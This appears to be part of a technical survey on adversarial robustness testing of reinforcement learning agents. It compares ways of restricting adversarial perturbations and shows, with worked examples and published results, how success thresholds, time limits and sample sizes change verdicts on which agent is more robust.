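Tseng and colleagues count a loss against a Go program only if an ordinary player could have done better from the same position. Other researchers try to exclude failures that aren't the agent's fault by limiting in advance what an attacker may change, but they disagree about the limit.

Suppose a car is approaching a crossing where a pedestrian is walking, so the right action is to brake. Any of the following might change:

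| Change | Small in every pixel? | Is braking still right for what the camera shows? | Could it happen without an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint, carefully chosen noise | Yes | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Camera tilted by one degree | No | Yes | Yes |
| Van parked near the crossing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pedestrian erased from the picture | No | No | Only through a fault, such as a frozen camera |

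A limit on numerical distance allows only the noise. It is easy to calculate and makes attacks comparable, and a change too faint to notice presumably doesn't alter which action is right. Some researchers directly require that the right action stay the same, which also allows the tilted camera and the van.

Others allow any situation like those the agent trained on, as in the maze study. The van then counts if the training streets had parked vans, and a failure there is hard to excuse because the agent had the chance to learn. Under the broadest view, close to Goodfellow's, anything counts, including the erased pedestrian, because attacks and accidents can fall outside a researcher's limits.

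### Small changes that hide what the agent needs

A small change to an observation can remove all the information an agent needs. Suppose a robot's sensor reads 0.02 when a gate is open and 0.00 when it is closed, and an attacker can change the reading by at most ε. If ε is 0.015, the attacker can make the sensor read 0.01 in both cases. If the gate is open half the time, no policy can choose correctly more than half the time. If ε is 0.02, the attacker can swap the two readings, so a robot that would always choose correctly from the true readings is wrong every time.

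In camera images, by contrast, a plainly visible change often leaves the content of the scene intact. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that noise of up to 15 brightness steps per pixel is easy to see in a driving simulator but doesn't move the pedestrians. Their attack instead uses an image generator to produce realistic false images. One version erases the pedestrians, and another shows the view from a car that has already passed the crossing, so a human driver who saw only these images would also drive on.

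Whether an adversarial change is small depends on how one measures it. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the false pictures from the first version scored 0.9990 on a standard measure of visual similarity, where 1 means identical. Pictures with noise of one brightness step scored 0.9972. Although the false pictures were slightly closer to the originals, they did more damage. An agent with a strong defence scored 21.8 in the game under the false pictures and 30.0 under the noise.

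The agent may still deserve some blame if it has other information. Pedestrians don't vanish between frames, so an agent with a memory might notice that something is wrong. The version that shows a consistent false journey avoids this problem, but a single true picture would expose it. According to Sun and colleagues, no existing attack fully manages to change a picture's meaning, fit the agent's recent observations and stay close to the truth at once.

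### Attacks that keep the best action the same

The gate also shows why an optimal robust policy may not exist, a difficulty that Zhang and colleagues raised in 2020. When the sensor reads 0.01, walking is best if the gate is open and waiting is best if it is closed, so no single policy is best in both states.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, remove the difficulty by restricting the attacker. If B(s) is the usual perturbation set around the true state s, the attacker may use only

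B*(s) = {ŝ in B(s) : the best action in ŝ is also the best action in s}

where the best action is the one with the highest expected return if the agent plays perfectly afterwards. Under this restriction, they prove that the optimal policy for the ordinary task is also the optimal policy under attack. The basic reason is simple. A perfect agent takes the best action for whatever state it observes, and this is also the best action for the true state, so the attacker can't cause a mistake. Any loss under such an attack is therefore avoidable.

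This rule can allow changes that a distance rule forbids. In the nine-cell grid, falsely reporting that the agent is still at the start breaks Rathbun and colleagues' distance rule. But if speed counts at all, the report satisfies Li and colleagues' rule, because the best move from both the start and the slippery cell is up. A perfect agent would move up with or without the false report.

Li and colleagues argue that small perturbations almost never change the best action, because this happens only when the true state is close to a tie between two actions. They estimate that about ε^d of states are this close, where d is the number of values in an observation. For an image with thousands of pixels, this share is practically zero.

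The estimate looks too optimistic. Suppose the states form a square with sides of length 1, and the best action is left in one half and right in the other. The two actions tie along a line down the middle, and a fraction 2ε of the square lies within ε of that line. With more dimensions the line becomes a surface, but the fraction is still 2ε, or about 0.8% when ε is 1/255. That is small, but an agent might spend much of its time near a tie, for instance when it has to pass an obstacle on one side or the other.

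The theory may also explain why ordinary agents are fragile. Their training reduces the average error in their estimates of each action's value. These estimates can be accurate on average and still have large errors in small regions close to almost every state. Li and colleagues therefore train agents to reduce an approximation of the largest error. In the Atari game RoadRunner, an ordinary agent scored 41,492 without an attack and 0 under a gradient attack with ε = 1/255. An agent trained by their method scored 49,700 without an attack and 43,286 under the same attack.

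The same defence did badly against the false pictures of Sun and colleagues, scoring 10.2 in Freeway, where it normally scores about 34. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the right action for a false picture can differ from the right action for the true one. But robustness under the action-preserving rule does not protect an agent against an attacker who ignores the rule.

In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build the restriction into the definition of the task and conclude that robustness need not reduce ordinary performance. In practice it often does. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots against the strongest attacker they could find. Compared with ordinary training, this lowered the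 return without an attack by 32% for Hopper, 56% for Walker2d, 68% for Ant and 72% for HalfCheetah. They think a very strong attacker makes learning stall at a safe but mediocre policy, and they got better results by moderating the attacker's strength.

The robots are an awkward test of the theory, though, because the proof assumes a finite list of actions and a robot's controls are continuous. The best force to apply at a joint probably changes slightly with almost any change in the robot's position, so a strict version of the rule would forbid nearly every attack.

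### Attacks that leave part of the reward within reach

An attack can preserve some of the return an agent could still earn, rather than preserving the best action. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* motivates this with the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground, where a wrong step does little harm, an attacker can hide almost everything from the agent and it can still recover. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing almost impossible, however long the agent trains. If the agent can cross another way with little loss of return, strong attacks near the bridge can usefully teach it to avoid the bridge. If the bridge is the only way across, attacks there have to be weak or the agent learns nothing.

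The definition compares three expected returns from the same state and action. V_clean is the best that any agent could achieve without an attack, V_worst is the best that any agent could achieve under the worst attack in the perturbation set, and V_attack is the best that an agent adapted to the attack in question could achieve. The attack is *α-reward-preserving* if

V_attack ≥ V_worst + α(V_clean − V_worst)

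for a chosen α between 0 and 1. Suppose V_clean is 100 and V_worst is 20.

| α | Return that must remain achievable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 44 |
| 0.6 | 68 |
| 1 | 100 |

With α = 0, the attacker can use anything in the perturbation set. With α = 1, an attack must not lower the best achievable return, but it may still fool a particular agent. For example, an attacker could invert the colours on the screen if the set allows it. The picture would contain as much information as before, and an agent trained on inverted colours could score 100, but one that wasn't might score nothing.

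Intermediate values of α balance normal performance against the worst case, which counts for more than normal performance when α is below 0.5 and for less when it is above. Suppose the bridge route is worth 100 without an attack and 0 under the worst one, while a detour is worth 90 and 70. If the attacker pushes each route's value down to its limit, the bridge is worth 60 and the detour 82 at α = 0.6, so the agent should take the detour. At α = 0.9 they are worth 90 and 88, so it should take the bridge. The two routes are equal at α = 0.875.

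The size of the perturbation set still matters. If the set is so large that both routes are worth 0 under the worst attack, then at α = 0.6 the bridge is worth 60 overall and the detour 54. The bridge is worth more at every α above 0, so the agent may learn to recover from attacks on the bridge but has no reason to avoid it.

Like τ, α is a threshold, but it applies to what some agent could still achieve rather than to what the tested agent achieves. If a goal is normally reachable, any α above 0 rules out attacks that make it unreachable. But α guarantees only a share of what was possible without the attack. For example, if the best agent had a 0.3 chance of success without an attack and no chance under the worst attack, α = 0.6 would guarantee a chance of only 0.18.

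### How the attack adapts its strength

Nobody can calculate these best achievable returns for a complex task, so the training method estimates them from the returns of a *reference policy*, a copy of the agent that lags slightly behind it. A standard gradient method chooses the direction of each attack. A second network estimates the return under attacks of different strengths, and the training method picks the strongest attack whose estimated return stays above the limit.

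The estimate assumes that later attacks will also respect the limit, which is why the permitted strength can vary from place to place. Suppose the limit is an expected return of 68. On open ground, a full-strength attack now might leave an expected return of 75, so it is allowed. On the bridge, the same attack might leave 25, so the attacker has to use a weaker one.

The method draws each attack's strength at random from an exponential distribution. The average attack is about a fifth as strong as the permitted maximum, and only about 1% of attacks exceed that maximum.

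The researchers tested this on HalfCheetah, starting from an agent that could already run and training it for another 30 million steps. Values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. Agents trained against attacks of one fixed strength did well at that strength but not at much lower or higher ones. Training with random strengths gave broader robustness, but the agent with α = 0.6 earned more reward both with and without attacks. In some additional tests, an agent trained at a single strength did slightly better than the α = 0.6 agent at that strength.

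The evidence is limited to one simulated robot, three training runs per setting, and attacks on observations. The test attacks came from the same simple families as the training attacks, and none used a trained attacker.

The practical method would also be a poor definition of an adversarial example. When the researchers calibrated their attacks on an agent that was no longer learning, they used the agent itself as the reference policy. An attack that ruined this agent's return would violate the limit, even if a better agent could easily have handled it. Weakening such attacks makes sense in training, but in a test it would remove the failures the tester most wants to find.

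### Tilted screens and brighter pictures

The restrictions so far exclude unfair changes, but Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, objects that limits on numerical distance also exclude fair ones. Korkmaz altered the screens of five Atari games in six simple ways: changing the brightness and contrast, blurring the image, rotating it, shifting it by a pixel or two, slightly changing its perspective, and adding compression artefacts. These changes require no knowledge of the agent, would hardly hinder a human player, and usually leave the right action the same.

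Korkmaz measured the damage on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the lowest possible score. In BankHeist, rotating the screen by 1.4 degrees had an impact of 0.997, compared with 0.982 for an attack optimised against the agent. In JamesBond, the optimised attack had an impact of 0.45 and the natural changes ranged from 0.64 to 0.91. However, the optimised attack is designed to find the smallest change that alters an action, so it isn't the most damaging attack available. The settings for the natural changes also differ between games, which suggests some tuning.

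Korkmaz then tested agents trained to resist small pixel changes with either the 2020 penalty of Zhang and colleagues or a similar method called RADIAL. In BankHeist and Pong, most of the natural changes ruined the performance of these adversarially trained agents as thoroughly as that of ordinary agents. Some milder changes affected only the adversarially trained agents. Raising the brightness by 3.1 to 20 units, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, made the adversarially trained agent's performance collapse but barely affected the ordinary agent.

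Korkmaz concludes that adversarial training makes agents less robust to natural changes. The results for brightness, contrast, rotation and compression support this over a wide range of settings, but blur is an exception. In BankHeist, blur had an impact of 0.003 on the agent with the 2020 penalty and 0.983 on the ordinary agent. One possible explanation is that pixel attacks mostly add fine detail to a picture, so training against them may protect an agent from changes in fine detail but leave it more exposed to broader ones.

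In a follow-up paper, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2024) found that robustly trained agents had different weaknesses from ordinary agents, and that these weaknesses varied more from moment to moment. Korkmaz also mentions a concern from research on classifiers that robust training can teach a network to ignore meaningful differences. For example, a robot that learned to ignore every change of 0.02 could not do its task at the gate.

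Sun and colleagues reply that a person can often see changes such as rotation, and that these changes don't alter the facts that matter for a decision, so an agent can undo them by reconstructing the true picture. In their Freeway test, an agent with this kind of defence still scored lower when the screen was rotated by one degree (27.2) than under pixel noise of 15 brightness steps (29.0).

### Onions on the counter

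The changes in Korkmaz's study affect only the picture. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) change the surroundings before the episode starts. They use Overcooked, a game in which two cooks, both controlled by one agent, make and serve onion soup. The attacker can make up to three changes, each of which puts an onion or a dish on an empty counter or puts onions in an empty pot.

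This budget is measured in objects rather than pixels. Each changed kitchen must also be one that the cooks could have produced from the normal start. The attacker avoids changes that the agent often saw in its own games, so the kitchens are unfamiliar to it.

The table gives average scores over six kitchen layouts. The third agent trained from varied starting arrangements. The fourth first learned to imitate its normal behaviour in altered kitchens and then trained in them, a method that Wang and Liu call BAT.

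| Agent | Normal kitchen | Random changes | Changes chosen to harm the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starts | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| BAT | 418 | 249 | 164 |

Three random objects were enough to eliminate most of the ordinary agent's score. RADIAL, which trained the agent to resist changes of up to one brightness step in its input, helped a little in the altered kitchens but lowered the score in normal ones by a third.

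Wang and Liu assume that the extra objects don't directly get in the agent's way. They don't calculate the best possible score in the altered kitchens, so some of the loss may be unavoidable. But when the changes were random, the BAT agent scored more than five times as much as the ordinary one, so most of the ordinary agent's loss must have been avoidable. A test that allowed only small numerical changes to the observation would have missed this weakness, because an onion on a counter completely changes some of the agent's input values.

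### Evidence for choosing a restriction

The best restriction probably depends on the purpose of the test. If the concern is a faulty or hacked sensor, the most useful evidence would be a record of how, and how far, real readings differ from the true values. If the errors are small and independent, a numerical limit is reasonable and ε could be set from the record, but such a limit isn't reasonable if cameras mostly slip, fog over or freeze.

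Someone debugging an agent needs to know whether a failure was avoidable. The most useful evidence is how well a person or a stronger agent performs when given the same altered observations, including the recent ones, and the size of the change matters much less.

A restriction on the adversarial changes used in training is justified if it produces better agents. To compare restrictions fairly, researchers would train agents under each one with the same amount of computation, then test them all on changes that none had trained on, such as tilted screens, moved objects and trained attackers. The HalfCheetah experiment compares several ways of setting an attack's strength, but doesn't test whether the benefits extend to other kinds of change.

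The best test of whether an agent is ready for use is the one that best predicts its failures in use. Researchers could compare the restrictions by scoring a dozen agents under each one, deploying them all on the same task, and checking which scores best match the failures that follow, but none of these studies did so.

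## How the choice of threshold changes the verdict on robustness

Testers who agree on which changes to allow may still disagree about which of two agents is more robust, because the answer can depend on the probability threshold τ. Suppose agents A and B face the same 1,000 mazes.

| Agent | Most mazes | Remaining mazes |
|---|---|---|
| A | p = 0.99 in 990 mazes | p = 0.05 in 10 mazes |
| B | p = 0.99 in 700 mazes | p = 0.60 in 300 mazes |

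The usual measures then rank the agents differently.

| Measure | A | B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial mazes at τ = 0.01 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Adversarial mazes at τ = 0.5 | 10 | 0 | B |
| Adversarial mazes at τ = 0.9 | 10 | 300 | A |
| Average p | 0.981 | 0.873 | A |
| Lowest p | 0.05 | 0.60 | B |

At a threshold of 0.01, an agent can fail 95% of its attempts at a maze and still pass. At 0.5, B passes every maze, even though it fails four times in ten in almost a third of them. At 0.9, a maze where A is nearly hopeless and one where B usually succeeds both count as failures. A's ten bad mazes barely change its average, and its lowest p would be the same if it had 500 bad mazes instead of ten.

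Judging whether an agent is robust overall also requires a limit on how many adversarial mazes it may have. Agent A passes and agent B fails if at most 1% of mazes may fall below a threshold of 0.9. The results reverse if no maze may fall below 0.5.

Whether agent A or B is preferable depends on how the mazes are chosen. If they are chosen at random, A fails in 1.9% of episodes and B in 12.7%. If an attacker always picks the agent's worst maze, A fails in 95% of episodes and B in 40%. If the attacker picks the maze in only some episodes and the rest are random, B is safer when the attacker's share is more than about 16% of all episodes.

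The threshold also affects how strong an attack appears. Suppose a weak attacker tries ten random mazes and keeps the one where the agent does worst. At τ = 0.5, this attack finds an adversarial maze for A about 10% of the time and never finds one for B. At τ = 0.9, its success rate is still about 10% against A but 97% against B.

Some searches don't use τ. The failure search by Uesato and colleagues stops at the first failed episode, which is reasonable if one failure would be a catastrophe. With random mazes, such a search would take about 52 episodes on average to find a failure by A and 8 to find one by B. But about half of A's first failures would happen in ordinary mazes, where it succeeds 99% of the time, so those failures would give no information about the ten bad mazes.

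### A reversal in published results

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested agents that steer a simulated robot around obstacles using laser range readings. They compared several ways of choosing training levels. One uses random levels. Another, SFL, ranks levels by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, which favors levels the agent solves only sometimes. A third, Perfect Regret, favors the solvable levels where the agent fails most, and requires knowing in advance which levels are solvable.

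The trained agents played 10,000 new levels, all solvable. The published grids sort these levels by how often each method solved them, in bands of ten percentage points. Adding up the cells gives the number of adversarial levels at three thresholds.

| Threshold | SFL | Perfect Regret | Random levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.1 | 28 | 37 | 179 |
| τ = 0.5 | 70 | 77 | 327 |
| τ = 0.9 | 203 | 165 | 614 |

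SFL has fewer adversarial levels than Perfect Regret at the two lower thresholds and more at the highest, but these differences are small and could be due to luck in training. Both methods clearly beat training on random levels at every threshold, though the improvement varies with the threshold. SFL has 84% fewer adversarial levels than random training at τ = 0.1 and 67% fewer at τ = 0.9.

Each solve rate in the grids is an average over ten training runs. A rate of 0.5 could therefore mean that every agent solves the level half the time, or that five agents always solve it and five never do. Applying a threshold to this average evaluates the training method rather than any particular agent.

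### Whether failures transfer between agents

In the maze study by Ruderman and colleagues, failures tended to transfer between agents. Measuring transfer requires choosing a threshold and comparing the result with how often the second agent fails anyway. At τ = 0.9, 30% of all mazes are adversarial for B, so by chance alone about three of A's ten adversarial mazes would also be adversarial for B, compared with none at τ = 0.5.

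The grids from Rutherford and colleagues also show how many adversarial levels two methods have in common.

| Threshold | SFL's adversarial levels that random training shares | Random training's adversarial levels that SFL shares |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.1 | 27 of 28 (96%) | 27 of 179 (15%) |
| τ = 0.5 | 65 of 70 (93%) | 65 of 327 (20%) |
| τ = 0.9 | 172 of 203 (85%) | 172 of 614 (28%) |

Nearly all the adversarial examples that defeat agents trained with SFL also defeat randomly trained agents, but SFL agents withstand most of the examples that defeat randomly trained ones. Raising the success threshold τ makes transfer between the two look weaker in one direction and stronger in the other.

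SFL and Perfect Regret have almost no failures in common. Of the 28 levels that are adversarial for SFL at τ = 0.1, Perfect Regret solves 27 at least 90% of the time. At τ = 0.9, the two agents share 4 adversarial levels, and chance alone would produce about 3. This shows that failures can transfer to one agent and not to another, but it doesn't contradict Ruderman and colleagues, who studied different agents and mazes.

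An agent's final version may not fail in the same situations as its earlier versions. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, train a failure predictor on outcomes recorded while an agent was still learning. They assume that situations in which the weaker versions failed are a good guide to what will challenge the final agent, though they recognise that it may have learned to handle those exact situations.

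In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a finished car-parking agent on 4,547 recorded situations. It passed in 71 situations recorded as failures, about 60% of the recorded failures, and failed in 20 recorded as passes. The failure rate fell from 2.6% in the record to 1.4%.

Some of these changes may not reflect any improvement. Biagiola and Tonella point out that an agent takes some random actions during training to explore, and these can cause failures. When p(x) is 0.60, two runs from the same situation give different results 48% of the time.

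### Absolute levels and drops from normal performance

A tester can also call a maze adversarial if the agent does much worse there than normal, say if p(x) is more than 0.3 below normal. If "normal" means the agent's average, the cutoff is 0.68 for A and 0.57 for B. A then has ten adversarial mazes, and B has none because its lower average gives it a lower cutoff. If "normal" means the median, which is 0.99 for both agents, the cutoff is 0.69 and B has 300 adversarial mazes.

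If an agent succeeded with probability p = 0.60 in every maze, no maze would count as adversarial under either version of the relative threshold, because the agent never does worse than usual. With an absolute threshold of 0.9, all 1,000 mazes would count as adversarial.

Relative measures are still useful when the same test is much harder for some robots than for others. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, tested five simulated four-legged robots on the same kinds of terrain. When trained on random terrain, one robot succeeded on 84.5% of fairly easy levels, while the other four succeeded on 14.9% to 34.9%. An absolute threshold would mostly show which robot suited the terrain, so Gilewicz and colleagues compare training methods separately for each robot.

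Another option is to rescale the scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual practice for Atari games, which sets random play at 0 and an average human at 1. If random play earns 200 points in a game and an average human earns 1,200, an agent with 700 points has a rescaled score of 0.5. A cutoff of 1 then means "as good as an average human" in every game, although that standard is much harder to meet in some games than in others.

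### Time limits and minimum scores

A longer time limit can change both how many mazes are adversarial and which agent looks better. Suppose A goes round in circles in its ten bad mazes, while B is slow in its 300. Doubling the time limit might leave A's results unchanged but raise B's p in its 300 bad mazes from 0.60 to 0.95. At τ = 0.9, B would then have no adversarial mazes and would look better than A.

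A longer limit has the opposite effect when the task is to last until the end. One of the agents that Xu and colleagues tested has to keep a simulated humanoid upright for 300 steps. A humanoid with a 0.1% chance of falling at each step would last 300 steps with probability 0.74, but 1,000 steps with probability 0.37. At τ = 0.5, its starting position is adversarial only under the 1,000-step limit.

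Using the same step limit for every robot isn't necessarily fair. Gilewicz and colleagues gave Spot 780 steps and the others 300, because Spot's top commanded speed is low for its size and it would otherwise have had less chance to cover the required distance.

Other criteria specify how long the agent must stay at its goal. In *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026), a vehicle with thrusters succeeds if it stays within 5 centimetres of a target for at least 50 consecutive steps, even if it drifts away afterwards. The paper also reports the vehicle's final distance from the target, which would reveal the drift, but only for successful episodes. The results therefore don't distinguish a failure that misses by 6 centimetres from one that misses by 6 metres.

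For tasks without a clear goal, the success criterion may be a minimum score. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) calls an episode a *reward fault* if its total reward is too low, and a *functional fault* if it includes an unsafe state such as a collision. The minimum reward, written τ, is a success criterion for an episode, not a probability threshold.

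Their example is a car that drives on a highway for ten seconds and gains a point for each step above 60 miles per hour and loses one for each step below. The minimum reward is 100. If there are 20 steps per second, three drives might turn out as follows:

| Drive | Total reward | Reward fault? | Functional fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 mph throughout | 200 | No | No |
| 70 mph, then a crash after 8 seconds | 160 | No | Yes |
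| 55 mph throughout | −200 | Yes | No |

Under the reward criterion, a drive that ends in a crash passes, while a safe but slow drive fails. Zolfagharian and colleagues search only for functional faults, which they consider more critical than reward faults.

Scores can also hide how close an agent came to failing. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) points out that every successful test in Cart Pole earns the same reward, even if the pole nearly falls.

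In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) use rewards only to guide their search and a separate rule to decide what counts as a fault. In their taxi game, a single illegal action, such as trying to drop off a passenger when the taxi is empty, is a fault, and so is driving into a wall. Some of these episodes might pass under a rule that required only that the passenger arrive. Because the study also fixes all the randomness, the verdict depends on the fault rule but not on τ.

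*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) covered 18 papers and found that test criteria vary from paper to paper. So if one paper reports 50 faults and another reports 500, those counts alone don't show which agent is safer.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

The choice of τ is easiest to justify when there is an alternative to using the agent. Suppose a robot's failure costs C, and sending a person instead costs H and always works. The robot's expected cost in situation x is (1 − p(x))C, so it is cheaper to send a person if

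(1 − p(x))C > H, which is the same as p(x) < 1 − H/C

The right threshold is τ = 1 − H/C, where H is the cost of a person and C is the cost of a failure. If a person costs $10 and a failure costs $100, τ is 0.9. If a failure costs $20 instead, τ is 0.5. The table shows the expected cost of one trip through each of the 1,000 mazes.

| Policy | Failure costs $100, τ = 0.9 | Failure costs $20, τ = 0.5 |
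|---|---|---|
| A makes every trip | $1,940 | $388 |
| A, with a person for its adversarial mazes | $1,090 | $298 |
| B makes every trip | $12,700 | $2,540 |
| B, with a person for its adversarial mazes | $3,700 | $2,540 |

When failures are cheap, the verdict that B has no adversarial mazes is right, because sending a person into its 300 weaker mazes would raise the total cost to $3,140.

The calculation assumes that somebody can recognise a bad maze before the robot enters it. It also assumes that all failures are equally serious, which is often untrue. In the parking task Biagiola and Tonella use, an episode fails if the car hits a parked vehicle or runs out of time. If a collision is a hundred times as serious as a delay, a single probability of reaching the goal can't represent both, and a tester would need a separate threshold for collisions.

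If a failure costs $1 million and a person still costs $10, τ is 0.99999, and every maze is adversarial for both agents. Kohli and colleagues have such cases in mind when they call very small failure probabilities unacceptable. Such a high threshold is easy to justify but hard to test, because distinguishing 0.99999 from 0.9999 takes a great many episodes.

Where costs are unknown, human performance can serve as a standard. If people find the goal in 97% of attempts, the threshold τ could be 0.97. A single average across mazes is too strict for mazes people find hard and too lenient for easy ones. Tseng and colleagues' standard for Go programs avoids this by judging a program against what a person could do from the same position.

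A legal or engineering requirement might also determine τ. If a contract allows a warehouse robot to get stuck ten times in 10,000 trips along a route, p has to be at least 0.999 on that route. The people who wrote the contract still chose the number, but presumably without knowing which agent it would favour.

Engineers can also use the threshold to define a physical limit. Gilewicz and colleagues make one terrain feature steadily harder and report the largest size at which a robot still succeeds 50% of the time. Suppose a robot climbs 3-centimetre steps 95% of the time, 4-centimetre steps 75% and 5-centimetre steps 55%. Its limit is 5 centimetres at τ = 0.5 but only 3 at τ = 0.9. A 50% threshold is convenient for comparing training methods, but few customers would want a robot that fails half the time.

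### Showing every threshold at once

Instead of choosing a threshold, a tester can plot the results for all of them. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a curve called a *performance profile*, which shows the share of scores above each value of τ. For K scores y₁ to y_K, it is

F(τ) = (number of scores with y > τ) / K

They use it to compare learning algorithms over many tasks and training runs, but it works equally well for one agent's success rates in many mazes. For A and B, it has four parts:

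| Range of τ | Share of A's mazes with p above τ | Share of B's mazes with p above τ |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 to 0.60 | 99% | 100% |
| 0.60 to 0.99 | 99% | 70% |
| Above 0.99 | 0% | 0% |

The curves cross at 0.60, so A is better at thresholds above 0.60 and B is better at thresholds below it, except at the two ends, where they tie. If one agent's curve were never below the other's, no choice of threshold could reverse the ranking. The area under each curve is the agent's average success rate. For A, this is 0.05 × 1 + 0.94 × 0.99 = 0.981.

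Common summary statistics lose much of this detail. Agarwal and colleagues note that a few unusual tasks can dominate the mean, while zero scores on nearly half the tasks don't change the median. They prefer the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of the scores, because it is less sensitive to outliers and needs fewer training runs. The interquartile mean is sensible for comparing algorithms but poorly suited to finding adversarial examples, which are outliers by nature. A's interquartile mean is 0.99, the same as it would be without the ten bad mazes.

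A performance profile doesn't show where an agent fails. Two agents could have identical curves and fail in completely different mazes, much as SFL and Perfect Regret do. Rutherford and colleagues show where agents fail with grids that compare methods level by level. Gilewicz and colleagues make a similar comparison and also check for luck by calculating how large a difference two identical agents would typically show.

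### Averaging over the worst situations

Another alternative is to report an agent's average success in its worst α% of situations. Statisticians call this kind of measure the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. Rutherford and colleagues calculate it as follows:

1. Generate 10,000 random levels that are possible to solve.
2. Run the agent for ten episodes on each.
3. Pick the α% of levels where it did worst.
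4. Run it again on those levels, and report its average success rate there.

For A and B, the result depends on α:

| Mazes included | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1% | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Worst 10% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Worst 30% | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.98 | 0.87 |

When agents are compared by their average success rate over the worst fraction α of mazes, B is better if α is below about 2.4%, and A is better if α is higher. The tester still has to choose α, but unlike a count of mazes below a threshold, this average reflects how badly an agent does in its worst mazes. If A's success rate in its ten bad mazes rose from 0.05 to 0.45, its average over the worst 1% would rise by the same amount, but its count at τ = 0.5 would stay at ten.

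In the robot navigation task, the methods that Rutherford and colleagues compared performed about equally well over all levels, but SFL did better than the other practical methods over a wide range of worst cases. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) reports a clearer reversal in the maze game Minigrid. Its training method, NCC, improved considerably on earlier methods' average solve rate only when it favoured levels that the agent sometimes solved. But on the worst solvable levels, a version of NCC that favoured levels with high regret did much better than any other method. The average came from a separate set of test mazes, which may explain part of the difference.

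Step 4 prevents a bias that can be large. Gilewicz and colleagues consider 2,000 levels that an agent solves exactly half the time. If a tester runs four episodes on each, the agent will by chance fail all four on about one level in sixteen and succeed only once on another quarter. The worst 25% of levels will then have an average success rate of 0.19 in these episodes, although the agent's true rate on them is 0.5. They avoid this bias by choosing the worst levels from one set of episodes and measuring success in another.

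The verdict also depends on which levels the test includes. If ten mazes with no route to the goal were added to the 1,000, they would make up almost all of the worst 1%, and both agents would score close to zero. Very hard levels cause a similar problem. On three of Gilewicz and colleagues' robots, no training method solved more than 5% of the levels at full difficulty. An average over the worst quarter can't exceed the overall average, so it would be at most 5% for every method and could hardly distinguish between them.

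Another version averages over the worst episodes instead of the worst situations. The textbook-style survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this kind of measure for safety-critical tasks and applies it to quantities that vary by degree, such as delay. It works badly for pass-or-fail results. Both A and B fail in more than 1% of their episodes, so the worst 1% are all failures for both.

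### The case for one threshold fixed in advance

Someone deciding whether to use an agent can set a single threshold and a limit on the number of adversarial situations, and the agent then either passes or fails. A curve of results across thresholds doesn't determine that decision by itself.

Fixing the threshold before the test also stops people from choosing it to suit the results. A's developers could choose τ = 0.9 and truthfully report that A has 97% fewer adversarial mazes than B, while B's developers could choose τ = 0.5 and truthfully report that B has none. Fixing the time limit, the minimum score and the range of mazes in advance prevents the same problem.

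Agarwal and colleagues describe a case where different scoring rules seem to have reversed a ranking. Some Atari studies report an algorithm's final score, while others report its highest score during training. CURL appeared to beat an older algorithm, DER, partly because CURL's developers had used a rule based on the highest score. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its scores were far higher than CURL's published results.

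A strict cutoff can still give strange results. Gilewicz and colleagues select the best training methods for each robot by keeping every method that a conventional significance test doesn't find significantly worse than the leader. On one robot, the leader succeeds 91.2% of the time. A method averaging 90.2% is excluded because its results are so consistent that the small gap is significant. Another method is included despite averaging only 70.3%, because its results vary so much between training runs. Agarwal and colleagues advise against such yes-or-no tests and prefer to report the size of a difference with its uncertainty range.

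Testers can commit to one threshold and still publish the curve of results across thresholds, since the same episodes provide both. A buyer whose failures cost $20 instead of $100 could then find the result at τ = 0.5 without repeating the test.

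## How many episodes it takes to show that an agent falls below a threshold

The comparison of agents A and B assumed that the tester knew p(x) for every maze. Unless the environment is small enough to compute p(x) exactly, a tester has to estimate it by running the agent several times from x and counting the successes. When p(x) is near the threshold, a small error in the estimate can change whether the agent is judged to fall below it.

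Agent B has 300 mazes where p is 0.60 and none where p is below 0.5. Suppose the tester runs ten episodes in each maze and flags every maze with fewer than five successes. A maze with p = 0.60 has about a 17% chance of being flagged, so the tester will wrongly flag about 50 of the 300. Agent A has ten mazes where p is 0.05, and the tester will almost certainly flag those ten and no others. The measured counts are about 10 for A and 50 for B, but the true counts are 10 and 0, so the test ranks the agents in the wrong order.

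More episodes reduce the error, but slowly:

| Episodes per maze | Chance of flagging a maze with p = 0.60 | Wrong flags among B's 300 mazes | Episodes for all 1,000 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 50 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 13% | 38 | 20,000 |
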